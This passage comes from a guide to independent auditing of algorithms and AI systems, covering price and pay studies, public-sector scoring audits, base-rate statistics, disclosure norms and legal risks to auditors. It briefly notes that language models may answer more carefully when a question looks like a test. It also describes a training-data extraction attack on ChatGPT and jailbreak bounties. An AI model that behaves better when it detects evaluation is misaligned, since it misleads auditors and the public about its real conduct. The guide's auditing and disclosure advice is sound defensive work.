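Of the 437 people who sent data, 193 provided complete and correct records. In these records, 74% of the products had more than one price. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The same basket from a Safeway in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93. Across the tests, basket totals varied by about 7%.

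Groundwork Collaborative calculated that the 7% difference would amount to roughly $1,200 a year for a household of four, using Instacart's estimate that such a household spends $17,424 a year on groceries. This is the weakest number in the study. In the five stores, the most expensive basket was between 4.5% and 8.4% above the cheapest, so the 7% evidently compares the two extremes. A family would lose $1,200 only if it always got the highest prices when it could always have got the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random and kept changing the groups, much of the difference would even out over a year.

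Instacart said it did assign them at random, by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. It described the tests as short-term and limited to ten retailers, and said most customers saw the standard price. Target, whose stores featured in two of the tests, said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how much to add. It ended the pricing programme on 22 December, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

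The volunteers differed from other customers. They were mostly Consumer Reports members and people who followed the organisers, and they had to manage a video call, an app and screenshots at once. Two simultaneous screenshots are still enough to prove that Instacart showed different prices, but this group is a poor guide to how many customers nationwide paid more. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender or income, which fits Instacart's account, but a test of 193 people across five stores could easily miss a small effect.

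### Uber drivers' pay

Screenshots capture one moment, so Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used Uber's own records to follow pay over years in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit that represents gig workers, requested the data on drivers' behalf under data protection law. The researchers analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers in Britain from 2016 to 2024 to find out what happened after February 2023, when Uber started to replace its fixed 25% commission with "dynamic pricing", under which passenger fares and driver pay vary independently.

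A workshop with 15 drivers helped decide what to measure. Uber counts only the time that a driver spends on a trip or on the way to a passenger. An employment tribunal had also counted the time spent waiting for work, and the choice changes the result. After inflation, these were the averages for the year on either side of the change:

| Working time | Pay per hour before | Pay per hour after | Change |
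|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting (tribunal) | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Trips and pickups only (Uber) | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The figures do not deduct fuel, insurance or maintenance. Responding earlier to a BBC report that Uber's cut was as high as 47%, an Uber spokesman said this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for years. The study partly supports him, since Uber's mean cut stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29% and the cut on some trips exceeded 50%.

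A stable average percentage cut can hide a rise in what Uber earns. Suppose Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found this pattern, with Uber taking a larger percentage of higher fares. The amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70.

Company records have gaps too. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing began, the files did not show what passengers had paid, so the comparison of Uber's cut skips the year just before the change. The researchers also could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from the effects of changes in demand or the number of drivers.

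Volunteer bias is a more serious problem here than in the Instacart study. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and those with a grievance are more likely to give their data to a workers' group. Following the same people over time does not fully solve this. Among 114 drivers with records from both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. An evenly split workforce would produce this sample if drivers whose pay fell were 4.4 times as likely to volunteer as those whose pay rose. That is a large difference, so it is more likely that pay fell for most drivers. The sample has a similar mix of men and women to the workforce, but this does not rule out bias that comes from drivers' reasons for joining. An auditor who expects a pay change should recruit drivers before it happens.

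### Consent and other people's privacy

Each Uber driver signed a document allowing Worker Info Exchange to request and receive their data for advocacy and research. The files covered years of a driver's work, so the first stage of cleaning took place in the non-profit's office, on a dedicated laptop that only one senior member of staff could use. The researchers received records without names or email addresses. A code replaced each driver's Uber number, so the driver or the non-profit could tell whose record it was, but the researchers could not.

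Data that users donate may expose other people who did not agree to take part. A driver can agree to share their own pay, but a trip record may also reveal where a passenger lives. A tenant who donates a conversation with a council's chatbot may have named a violent partner or described a child's illness. The auditor should decide which fields the question requires and delete the rest before the analysis starts. To compare hourly pay, for example, researchers need to know how long each trip took and what the driver was paid for it, but not the passenger's address.

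The people in Grok's images had no say either. Fontana and colleagues ran their AI model on their own computers, so they did not have to send the pictures to another company, and they did not publish raw conversations or images. Bouchaud also withheld the most harmful examples. AI Forensics later reported suspected images of minors to the French authorities.

A company under audit can identify volunteers even after their names are removed, because it has the original records. Uber, for example, could match a published list of trip times and payments to a driver within minutes. Auditors who fear retaliation should publish averages for groups large enough that nobody can pick out one person's pay.

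## Auditing systems used by public authorities

Outsiders can't submit test cases to a welfare office's fraud-scoring system or to police face-recognition cameras. People who are scored by such a system rarely have a copy of their score to donate, and many don't know they were scored. So the auditor has to start with the authority's own documents.

### Finding the system

Some governments publish lists of the systems they use. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes Smart Check, which helped Amsterdam's staff decide which welfare applications to investigate, and names the impact assessments the city carried out, so an auditor can ask for them. The American federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them classed as high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Researchers have listed 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin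 America, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that information on who operates them or whether they are still in use is mostly missing.

Where no list exists, purchasing records are the best substitute. For Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), researchers searched two years of security purchases on the procurement websites of Argentina's national government and the city of Buenos Aires, then examined 11 of them in detail. The technical specifications attached to each purchase described what the authority wanted the product to do. This method misses anything bought under a secrecy clause.

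Buenos Aires does not publish the locations of its surveillance cameras, so volunteers searched Google Street View images of the streets within eight blocks of the National Congress, noted every camera they could see, and checked one another's lists. The resulting map shows where the authorities could use face recognition on protesters, but not whether they do.

### Asking for documents

BOSCO is a welfare program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills in Spain. Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, began investigating it after dozens of calls from people who had been wrongly turned down. Civio asked for the source code in 2018. The national transparency council granted it only the technical documentation and test results, but Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that these were enough to find a fault. AlgorithmWatch's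 *Spain* gives the example of a widowed pensioner whose income is over the limit. She might still qualify because of her status, but BOSCO would reject her automatically.

Auditors should therefore ask for specifications and test results as well as code, in separate requests so that a fight over the code doesn't hold up the rest. For a scoring system, the most useful items are:

- the contract and the technical specification;
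- the list of variables, with the source of each;
- the outcome that the model predicts, and the score that triggers action;
- the rules for leaving people out of the training data;
- monthly counts of people flagged, investigated and cleared, broken down by group.

Auditors who rely on willing authorities will probably see the more careful systems and miss the worst ones. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for Smart Check's code and documents in 2023, the city released them at once, although similar requests elsewhere had taken more than a year. Amsterdam's officials had worked hard to make the system fair and, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, were confident that they had succeeded. In Argentina, Amnesty International sent the authorities four requests and waited about six or seven weeks for each reply, and most of the replies were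 partial.

### Reasons for secrecy

Authorities often say that people will cheat if they know how a system works. This argument has some merit for a fraud score, since claimants who know which answers raise the score can change them. It is very weak for BOSCO, because that system is supposed to apply eligibility rules that are already public. Even a fraud office can publish its error rates, which are of little use to someone trying to cheat, and keep the exact variables and thresholds confidential.

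The Spanish government refused to release BOSCO's code, citing its inspection and control functions and several other exemptions without explaining how they applied. Spain's Supreme Court ordered the code's release (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). Civio (2025) reports that the judges called the list of exemptions "inconsistent and unfounded".

The government also argued that releasing any source code makes a system vulnerable. The court replied that accepting this argument would rule out every request for code, and that outside scrutiny can expose weaknesses for officials to fix. It acknowledged that both the risk and the benefit were hypothetical, and said that judges must weigh the particular risks in each case.

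Privacy is a good reason to withhold applicants' records, but not the program that processes them. The Spanish court accepted this distinction.

Contracts with private companies are a harder obstacle. The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for welfare, and its IT department refused to release the source code because the company that built it had "rights over" it. Amnesty International (2024) points out that Indian law allows disclosure of trade secrets when the larger public interest warrants it, and that the department did not consider this. The BOSCO ruling would help little in such a case, because the court gave weight to the Spanish state's ownership of the software. In Amnesty International's experience, nearly all successful audits based on information requests have involved systems that the public body built or owned.

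Even a win in court may not produce the documents. Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025, seven years after Civio requested the code, but Civio still did not have it at the end of that year. Civio has counted 1,266 transparency rulings that Spanish public bodies failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025.

### What a court can uncover

A judge can demand records that nobody could get through an information request. In 2020 the Argentine non-profit ODIA sued the city of Buenos Aires over a face-recognition system that the police could legally use only to find fugitives. CELS, a human rights organisation, joined the case. According to a WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center, when Judge Andrés Gallardo visited the surveillance centre, the city's security minister assured him that nobody could add people who weren't fugitives to the search list.

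CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires* (2023) describes how Gallardo tested this. He obtained the national list of fugitives, asked the national identity registry whose biometric data it had sent to the city, and compared the two. The list had at most 35,000 entries, but the city had made 9,392,372 requests for biometric data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*.

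The city's security ministry replied that it also requested such data for other court-authorised procedures (Biometric Update, *Argentine judge demands answers on how police got irregular biometrics access*). This could explain many of the requests, so the nine million figure does not prove that police misused the cameras. Better evidence comes from the court-ordered examination of the system, which found search records for 15,459 people who were not on the fugitive list. The court also found that someone had manually erased at least 356 records, and that 17 administrator accounts with unrestricted access could not be traced to a person. Nobody can now establish whether the erased searches were legal. Anyone bringing a similar case should ask the court at the start to order the authority to preserve its logs.

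The case also shows why auditors need to examine more than the accuracy of the face matching. The city blamed wrongful stops on errors in the fugitive database, and in several of them the system had recognised the right person but the warrant had expired or was invalid. A laboratory test with photographs would have counted these matches as successes, even though the people stopped spent up to three hours in custody.

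Litigation is slow and unpredictable. The expert report took until July 2022, and a higher court then removed Gallardo from the case. His successor declared the system's use unconstitutional that September. In 2024 a court kept the system off because the city and the civil-society groups had not agreed how to audit it, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. The system was still suspended in August 2026.

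### Testing the model

Amsterdam's Smart Check scored each welfare application on 15 variables, which did not include gender or ethnicity. If the score exceeded 0.56, the application went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the method.

Data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports therefore wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals for each group. For the original model, the results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens were:

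| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse by the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse by the last. The measures conflict because about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. When these rates differ, equalising one measure generally makes another less equal. The rates are also open to question because they depend on caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were subjective. An auditor should publish all four measures, not just the one chosen in advance.

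The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It retrained the model with different weights for Western and non-Western applicants, and the gap between them almost disappeared. But when the city tried the model on live applications from June to August 2023, Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, which it was meant to reduce. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. An auditor who had tested the retrained model only on old applications would have reported that the bias was nearly gone.

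This kind of remote testing requires the auditor to trust the city, which could have invented the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the results largely matched internal reports, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier analysis. To guard against errors, an auditor can include a few tests with known answers, such as a small file of made-up applications it has already scored with the released model.

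If an authority publishes its method but withholds the model, an auditor may be able to rebuild the model. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires did this for a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta, and found contaminated training data and a biased database. Civio built a simulator of the risk table that Spanish prisons have used since 1993 in decisions on temporary release. Auditors can use a rebuilt model to find a bad rule or a flawed design, but they can't tell how often the real system harms people unless they also know whom that system scores.

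### Four faults to look for

Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe four faults that they have found repeatedly in their evaluations. Their fullest example is a Latin American model that uses 280 variables to score 3.9 million children, to help local offices decide which families need attention. They audited it for a ministry in 2019 and 2020. The report was never released and they do not name the country, so outsiders cannot check their figures.

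The first fault is that the ministry wanted to find children whose rights were at risk, but the model predicts which children will enter a programme that separates them from their families. The developers had tried five possible outcomes to predict and picked the one the model predicted best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise, or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore steers caseworkers towards children who resemble the agency's past cases. An auditor can detect this fault from documents alone, by comparing the system's stated purpose with the outcome in the training data.

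The second fault is an accuracy claim that is misleading when the event is rare. Suppose a council uses a model to look for children in danger among 10,000 families, 1% of whom are at risk. The model correctly flags 90% of the families at risk and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not at risk | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
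| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged families, or about 15%, are at risk. The council could still truthfully say the model is 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 families correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.

With p as the share of families at risk, r as the share of those that the model catches, and f as the share of other families that it wrongly flags,

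share of flagged families at risk = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Keeping r at 90% and f at 5%, the result depends heavily on p:

| Share at risk | Share of flagged families at risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 7% | 58% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 5% |

A model can therefore look excellent in testing but do badly in use. More than half the applications in Amsterdam's training data counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports suggests the city set its threshold too low as a result.

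About 3 in 1,000 children experience the separation that the child-risk model predicts. The developers reported an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that the model has a 94% chance of ranking a child who is later separated above one who is not. That figure doesn't depend on how rare separation is, so a caseworker can't use it to work out how many alerts are false. At the threshold for alerts, the model flagged 73% of the children who were later separated. If that threshold flags the 5% of children with the highest scores, then out of 100,000 children the model flags 5,000, of whom 219, or about 4%, are later separated.

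A model can be useful even if only a low percentage of the families it flags are at risk. In the council example, a caseworker who visits flagged families will find one at risk 15 times as often as a caseworker who visits families at random. The 495 wrongly flagged families lose little if a flag leads to an offer of childcare, but a great deal if it leads to a police visit or a stopped payment. An auditor should therefore report both the number of false alarms and what happens to the people wrongly flagged.

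The third fault is scoring people unlike anyone in the training data. The developers of the child-risk model excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents from the training and test data. The ministry still scored these children every month, although nobody had measured how accurate the model was for them. An auditor can find such groups by comparing the exclusion rules in the technical documents with the list of people the live system scores.

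The fourth is bias that remains after protected traits are removed. The developers had excluded indigenous status, but the model still gave indigenous children higher scores than other children, presumably because other variables, such as parents' education and the income of the municipality, carry some of the same information. Higher scores alone don't prove error, since the agency may separate indigenous children from their families more often, whether because of greater need or past prejudice. To find out, the auditor has to compare error rates between the groups, which requires knowing which children are indigenous. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore recommend that the authority record the trait for testing only and keep it out of the model.

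### Checking decisions against people's cases

Amnesty International spent 2023 trying to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from up to 30 government databases. The system has to determine whether two records with slightly different names or addresses belong to the same person. If the matching is too loose, it will confuse strangers with each other, and if it is too strict, it will miss real matches.

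The researchers could not get the state's version, so they planned to test EntityMatch, the general product it is based on. They knew the format of the state's data from other people's information requests, and would send EntityMatch invented records in that format to see which ones it matched. Amnesty International never completed the test, because the product cost too much and buyers might have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Even a successful test would not have revealed the state's own settings or the errors in its data.

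Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her subsidised food because Telangana's algorithm had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Al Jazeera's investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), confirmed three such cases by visiting the people concerned. A state official dismissed the findings, saying that Al Jazeera had highlighted a single case, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*.

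In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to verify about 1.9 million cancelled food cards in the field, and the results provide a better answer to the official. The state received 491,899 applications. By July it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. Al Jazeera compared this rate with the state's claim that the system links a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases.

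The two figures measure different things. The 7.5% covers refusals for any reason, and only among people who applied for the check. People with a strong case were probably more likely to apply, which would make 7.5% too high for the whole group, but some of them may never have heard about the check. Some of those approved may also have become eligible only after losing their cards. If all 15,471 had been eligible from the start, they would make up 0.8% of the 1.9 million, not counting pending applications. To estimate a rate for everyone, the state would have to visit the households in a random sample of cancelled cards, whether or not they had applied.

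### Watching how officials use the system

Authorities often reply that a person makes the final decision. Telangana's officials could overrule Samagra Vedika if they gave reasons and evidence. Bee found the registration number of the car and traced its real owner. The officials accepted that the system had made a mistake, then turned her down anyway, saying her family's income was too high, which Al Jazeera reports was untrue.

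An auditor can take cases where the system was later found to be wrong and count how many of those errors officials caught. This is more informative than how often officials overrule the system, because a low rate may mean either that they defer to it or that it is usually right. Interviews and case files can then show what the officials checked. In Buenos Aires, the national criminal records office confirmed that in some detentions the police had not checked the warrant against the person's identity document or biometrics before acting on the system's alarm.

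## Checking, disclosing and publishing the findings

Before auditors publish, someone who did not do the work should try to prove them wrong, because a company that finds one bad entry in the answer key has an excuse to dismiss the rest of the findings.

### Checks before publication

The second scorer should check answers that passed as well as those that failed. Suppose the auditor has scored 1,000 of the council chatbot's answers and marked 140 wrong. A benefits adviser then rereads those 140 and a random 86 of the 860 that passed, without seeing the marks. The adviser clears 14 of the 140, which would cut the failure rate to 12.6%, but also finds two wrong answers among the 86. That implies about 20 wrong answers among the 860, so the corrected rate is 14.6%. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true number among the 860 could be from about 2 to 70. An auditor who finds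 any wrong answers among those that passed should check more of them.

In an independent rerun, one person recalculates every published figure from the raw answers to catch spreadsheet errors, and someone else puts fresh questions of the same kinds to the chatbot. A failure rate of 20% on 100 fresh questions would be consistent with the original 14%, because the margin on the difference is about eight points. A rate of 30% would mean that the chatbot had changed or that one of the tests was flawed.

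The auditor should also look for innocent explanations. The answer key may be out of date, the tester's browser may have translated the Polish questions, or the software firm may have been trying a new version on some visitors. Sorting the failures by day, tester and device often reveals these causes. If 30 of the 40 wrong answers in Polish came on one afternoon, the search tool may have been down. Only the company can confirm some explanations, such as whether its safeguards run on the developer interface. Anthropic disputed the midterm voting test on that point.

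### Audit cards

Readers can't judge a result without knowing how the auditor got it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard record with six parts, in which auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits. For an invented audit of the council's chatbot, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who did it | Two researchers and a benefits adviser from a tenants' charity that has campaigned against the council's rent policy |
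| What they tested | Answers to tenants in arrears, in English and Polish. The results lapse if the council changes the model, the instructions or the benefit rules |
| How | 200 questions in each language, asked once, 3 to 7 March. Scoring rules written on 20 February |
| Access and resources | Public web page only, with no version number. Five weeks and £6,000 |
| Integrity | The charity chose the target and a foundation paid. Neither the council nor the software firm could change the report |
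| Review | A university statistician recalculated the figures. The council had ten working days to reply. Corrections go to a named address |

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 published evaluations of advanced AI models from 0 to 2 on each part. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what they covered, but only 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity. Just three gave any details of how the organisation chose its auditors, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. None described what would make its results out of date.

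Many of those reports came from the models' own developers, so the scores are weak evidence about campaign groups. The scores also measure only disclosure, so auditors who disclose that nobody reviewed their report, and explain why, can get full marks for review. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the extra paperwork could burden small organisations, but a table like this one takes an afternoon if the auditor has kept notes.

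The statement of limits also protects the auditor from having its methods used as an endorsement. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The claim did not address the legal challenges to how Clearview had obtained its face photographs.

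### When a company recognises the test

In 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to avoid officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. Uber looked for signs such as a payment card linked to a police credit union, or someone repeatedly opening the app near a government office. It then showed those people cars that did not exist. A chatbot company could similarly try to detect auditors by looking for hundreds of similar questions from one address, or for new accounts that never ask a follow-up question.

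Special treatment can be unintentional, since a language model may answer more carefully if a question reads like a test. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues on substituted answers, outputs alone did not reveal the swap, so a field auditor has to make the test hard to recognise.

The auditor should test without notice, so that the company can't prepare for a known date. The auditor should also reword the questions and spread them across accounts, devices and times of day, so that the company can't pick them out with a simple rule. Repeating the test months later can catch a company that behaves well only while it expects scrutiny.

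The auditor can also check directly for special treatment. Suppose the auditor's own accounts get wrong answers to 5% of 300 questions, while volunteers asking similar questions on their phones get wrong answers to 15% of 300. The gap of ten percentage points, give or take 4.7, is too large to attribute to chance. It doesn't prove cheating, because the volunteers' settings or account histories may differ from the auditor's. If the two groups swap phones and the higher error rate stays with the volunteers' phones, the cause lies in the devices or accounts rather than in how each group writes its questions.

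A company may also correct only the examples it has seen, so the auditor should keep about a quarter of the questions secret until after a retest. If the failure rate falls from 14% to 2% on the published questions but stays at 13% on the secret ones, the company has corrected the published examples without fixing the underlying fault.

### Warning the company

Auditors contact a company before publication to get its reply, which takes days. Sometimes they also give it time to repair a fault that others could exploit, which can take months. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, after the 90-day wait customary in computer security.

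Ninety days would be far too long to withhold a finding that the council's chatbot gives tenants the wrong appeal deadline. No attacker gains from the finding, and tenants who hear about it can check their own deadlines. The 90-day period is the only one in this table that is an established custom, and the others are rules of thumb.

| Finding | Tell the company | Publish |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information that people are acting on now | The same day | A short warning within two days, the full report later |
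| Inaccurate or unequal answers without immediate danger | Ten working days before publication | On the planned date, with the reply |
| A way to extract private data or dangerous instructions | The same day | After the repair or 90 days, without the working prompt |

The auditor should save all the evidence before contacting the company, since the company may change the system soon afterwards. The company needs the findings, the method and enough examples to check them, but not the secret questions or the names of people who complained. If it repairs the fault before publication, the auditor should report the results from before and after the repair, with their dates. A company that asks for more time should say how it will use that time, and it should never get a veto over publication.

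### Illegal and dangerous material

Sexual images of children need separate handling, because possessing or copying them is a crime in many countries, even for research. An auditor should never ask a system to produce one. Someone who comes across such an image should not download, screenshot or forward it. They should note the address and time and report it to a hotline, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain or the CyberTipline in the United States. An audit like those of Grok needs legal advice before it starts, because collection software may save an illegal image before anyone sees it.

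If a chatbot gives usable instructions for a weapon, the auditor should encrypt the answer, limit who can read it, tell the provider and publish only a description. If a donated conversation suggests that someone is in immediate danger, the auditor should call the emergency services before continuing the audit.

### Shared reports of AI faults

A tester usually reports a fault to one company, even though twenty chatbots may run on the same model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a shared reporting system based on the one for software vulnerabilities. Testers would file a standard report with the system's version, the steps that reproduce the fault, the policy it breaks and the people it could harm. Providers would accept reports about many kinds of fault, not just security holes, and promise not to punish testers who follow the rules. A coordination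 centre would pass each report to the other companies affected.

Companies have adopted parts of this, mainly for dangers they already worried about. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, in tests focused on dangerous weapons or biology. Both chose who could take part, and OpenAI required a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes do not cover a report that a chatbot quotes last year's housing rates. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs fault-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that its clients can adopt for their own systems. The auditor of the council's chatbot still has to write to the council, the software firm and the AI company separately.

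### Legal risks

| Risk | What can trigger it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the terms of service | Automated collection, invented identities, borrowed logins | Have a lawyer read the terms before the test |
| Computer-misuse law | Getting past a login or block without permission | Stay on public pages and the auditor's own accounts |
| Privacy law | Keeping other people's messages or pictures | Collect only the fields the question requires |
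| Defamation | Accusing a company of more than the data support | Publish counts and examples, and leave out guesses about motive |
| Subpoena, a legal demand for documents | A lawsuit or political inquiry | Store names separately, delete on a fixed schedule, and stop deleting when a demand is likely |
| Account ban | The company notices the test | Save each answer at once and never use personal accounts |

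The main American anti-hacking law allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and a test for biased answers may not count as security research. Using an AI agent to run the test doesn't remove the risk. Techdirt's *9th circuit* reported in August 2026 on an appeals court ruling that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under this law, though it can be hard to work out which person.

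Facebook used its terms of service against two projects that relied on volunteers. Researchers at New York University had asked people to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, and in August 2021 it disabled the accounts of two of them, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. It cited users' privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. An FTC official replied that the settlement did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. AlgorithmWatch ended a similar study of Instagram in July 2021 after a meeting with Facebook left it fearing a lawsuit. Facebook denied having threatened to sue.

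### X's lawsuits

X sued CCDH in July 2023 over its reports on hate speech. According to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*, X claimed that CCDH had violated a computer-hacking law and X's terms of service, which ban scraping. The hacking claim alleged that CCDH had used another organisation's login to enter a monitoring service. X sought compensation for millions of dollars in lost advertising. It did not sue for defamation, and the Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil-liberties groups argued that a company should not be able to use a ban on scraping to avoid the high standard for defamation claims.

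Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit against CCDH in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X appealed, arguing that the lawsuit concerns how CCDH obtained the data rather than what it published, and that CCDH is an activist organisation that was not gathering news (MediaPost, *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*).

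If the court accepts the first part of that argument, a civil-society auditor could publish accurate findings and still owe damages for how it collected the data. If legal protection covers only newsgathering, many campaign groups and unions could fall outside it. The appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

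Even a successful defence is expensive, and a ruling in one country may not end the dispute. X has also sued Media Matters, an American watchdog, in Ireland and Singapore. An American judge blocked those lawsuits, but an appeals court lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to seek it. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) adds that the group said it had spent millions of dollars on the fight. Before publishing, a small auditor should find a lawyer and check what its insurance covers, including claims abroad.

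### Subpoenas and visa bans

Governments can pressure auditors too. A US House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the programme lost its funding and leadership under pressure from that inquiry, document demands and private lawsuits, and eventually closed.

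On 23 December 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress opinions they opposed. They were Imran Ahmed of CCDH, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German non-profit HateAid, and the former European commissioner Thierry Breton. Ahmed was a permanent resident of the United States. Rubio had declared him deportable four days before the ban, and on 25 December a judge temporarily blocked his detention.

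The government objected to more than research. CCDH had also pressed advertisers and platforms to act on its findings, and HateAid helps targets of online abuse get content removed. But avoiding campaigns may not protect an auditor, because an internal cable that month told consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or "trust and safety".

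The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which formed in 2022 after Facebook's dispute with the New York University team, challenged the policy in March 2026. The coalition, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, told the court that some foreign members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and that it had suspended its own in-person events in the United States. In a preliminary decision on 14 July, the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by burdening speech because of its viewpoint. The account of lost research comes from the coalition itself.

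However, on 8 September Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's own suit. Singh and Raymond (2026), in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, report that she thought he "very well may have valid causes of action", but concluded that a recent appeals ruling left her without jurisdiction. She kept the ban on detaining him for five more business days so that he could appeal. CCDH says in *We will not be silenced* (2026) that it asked her to extend the ban. An audit team with foreign members in the United States should get immigration advice before it puts their names on a report.

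### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects auditors who follow stated conditions. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow the companies' disclosure rules, and not to close those researchers' accounts. For the second promise, companies would either let an independent body decide who qualifies or provide a fair appeals process.

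Raji's 2021 proposal, described by Stanford HAI, relies on the state instead. An independent board would certify auditors and set standards for their work, and a regulator such as the FTC would obtain data for them. With certification, a judge could easily tell an auditor from an intruder. But Raji conceded that the field had no agreed standards, so a board that started work now could exclude small groups for lacking credentials nobody has defined.

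Companies have good reasons to resist a blanket immunity. In 2014 an academic at Cambridge used a personality quiz to collect data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and the data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use even a developer interface to extract training data, copy a model's abilities or defeat its safeguards. A rival or a criminal can call this an audit, and the company often can't tell from the traffic whether it is one.

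These reasons support attaching conditions to the protection, not denying it. The conditions could require the auditor to use only its own accounts or those of consenting volunteers, avoid overloading the service, secure any personal data, report exploitable faults before publishing them, and disclose its method and funding. The immunity would cover claims about breaking the terms of service or getting round a technical block, but not claims about selling the data, stealing a model or publishing falsehoods.

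But if auditors have to register with the company before each test, the company can recognise the test. It would be better for them to file a dated plan with a university or regulator, which would confirm it only if a dispute arose. A company's promise can't protect auditors from a subpoena or a visa ban, so they would still need help from the courts.

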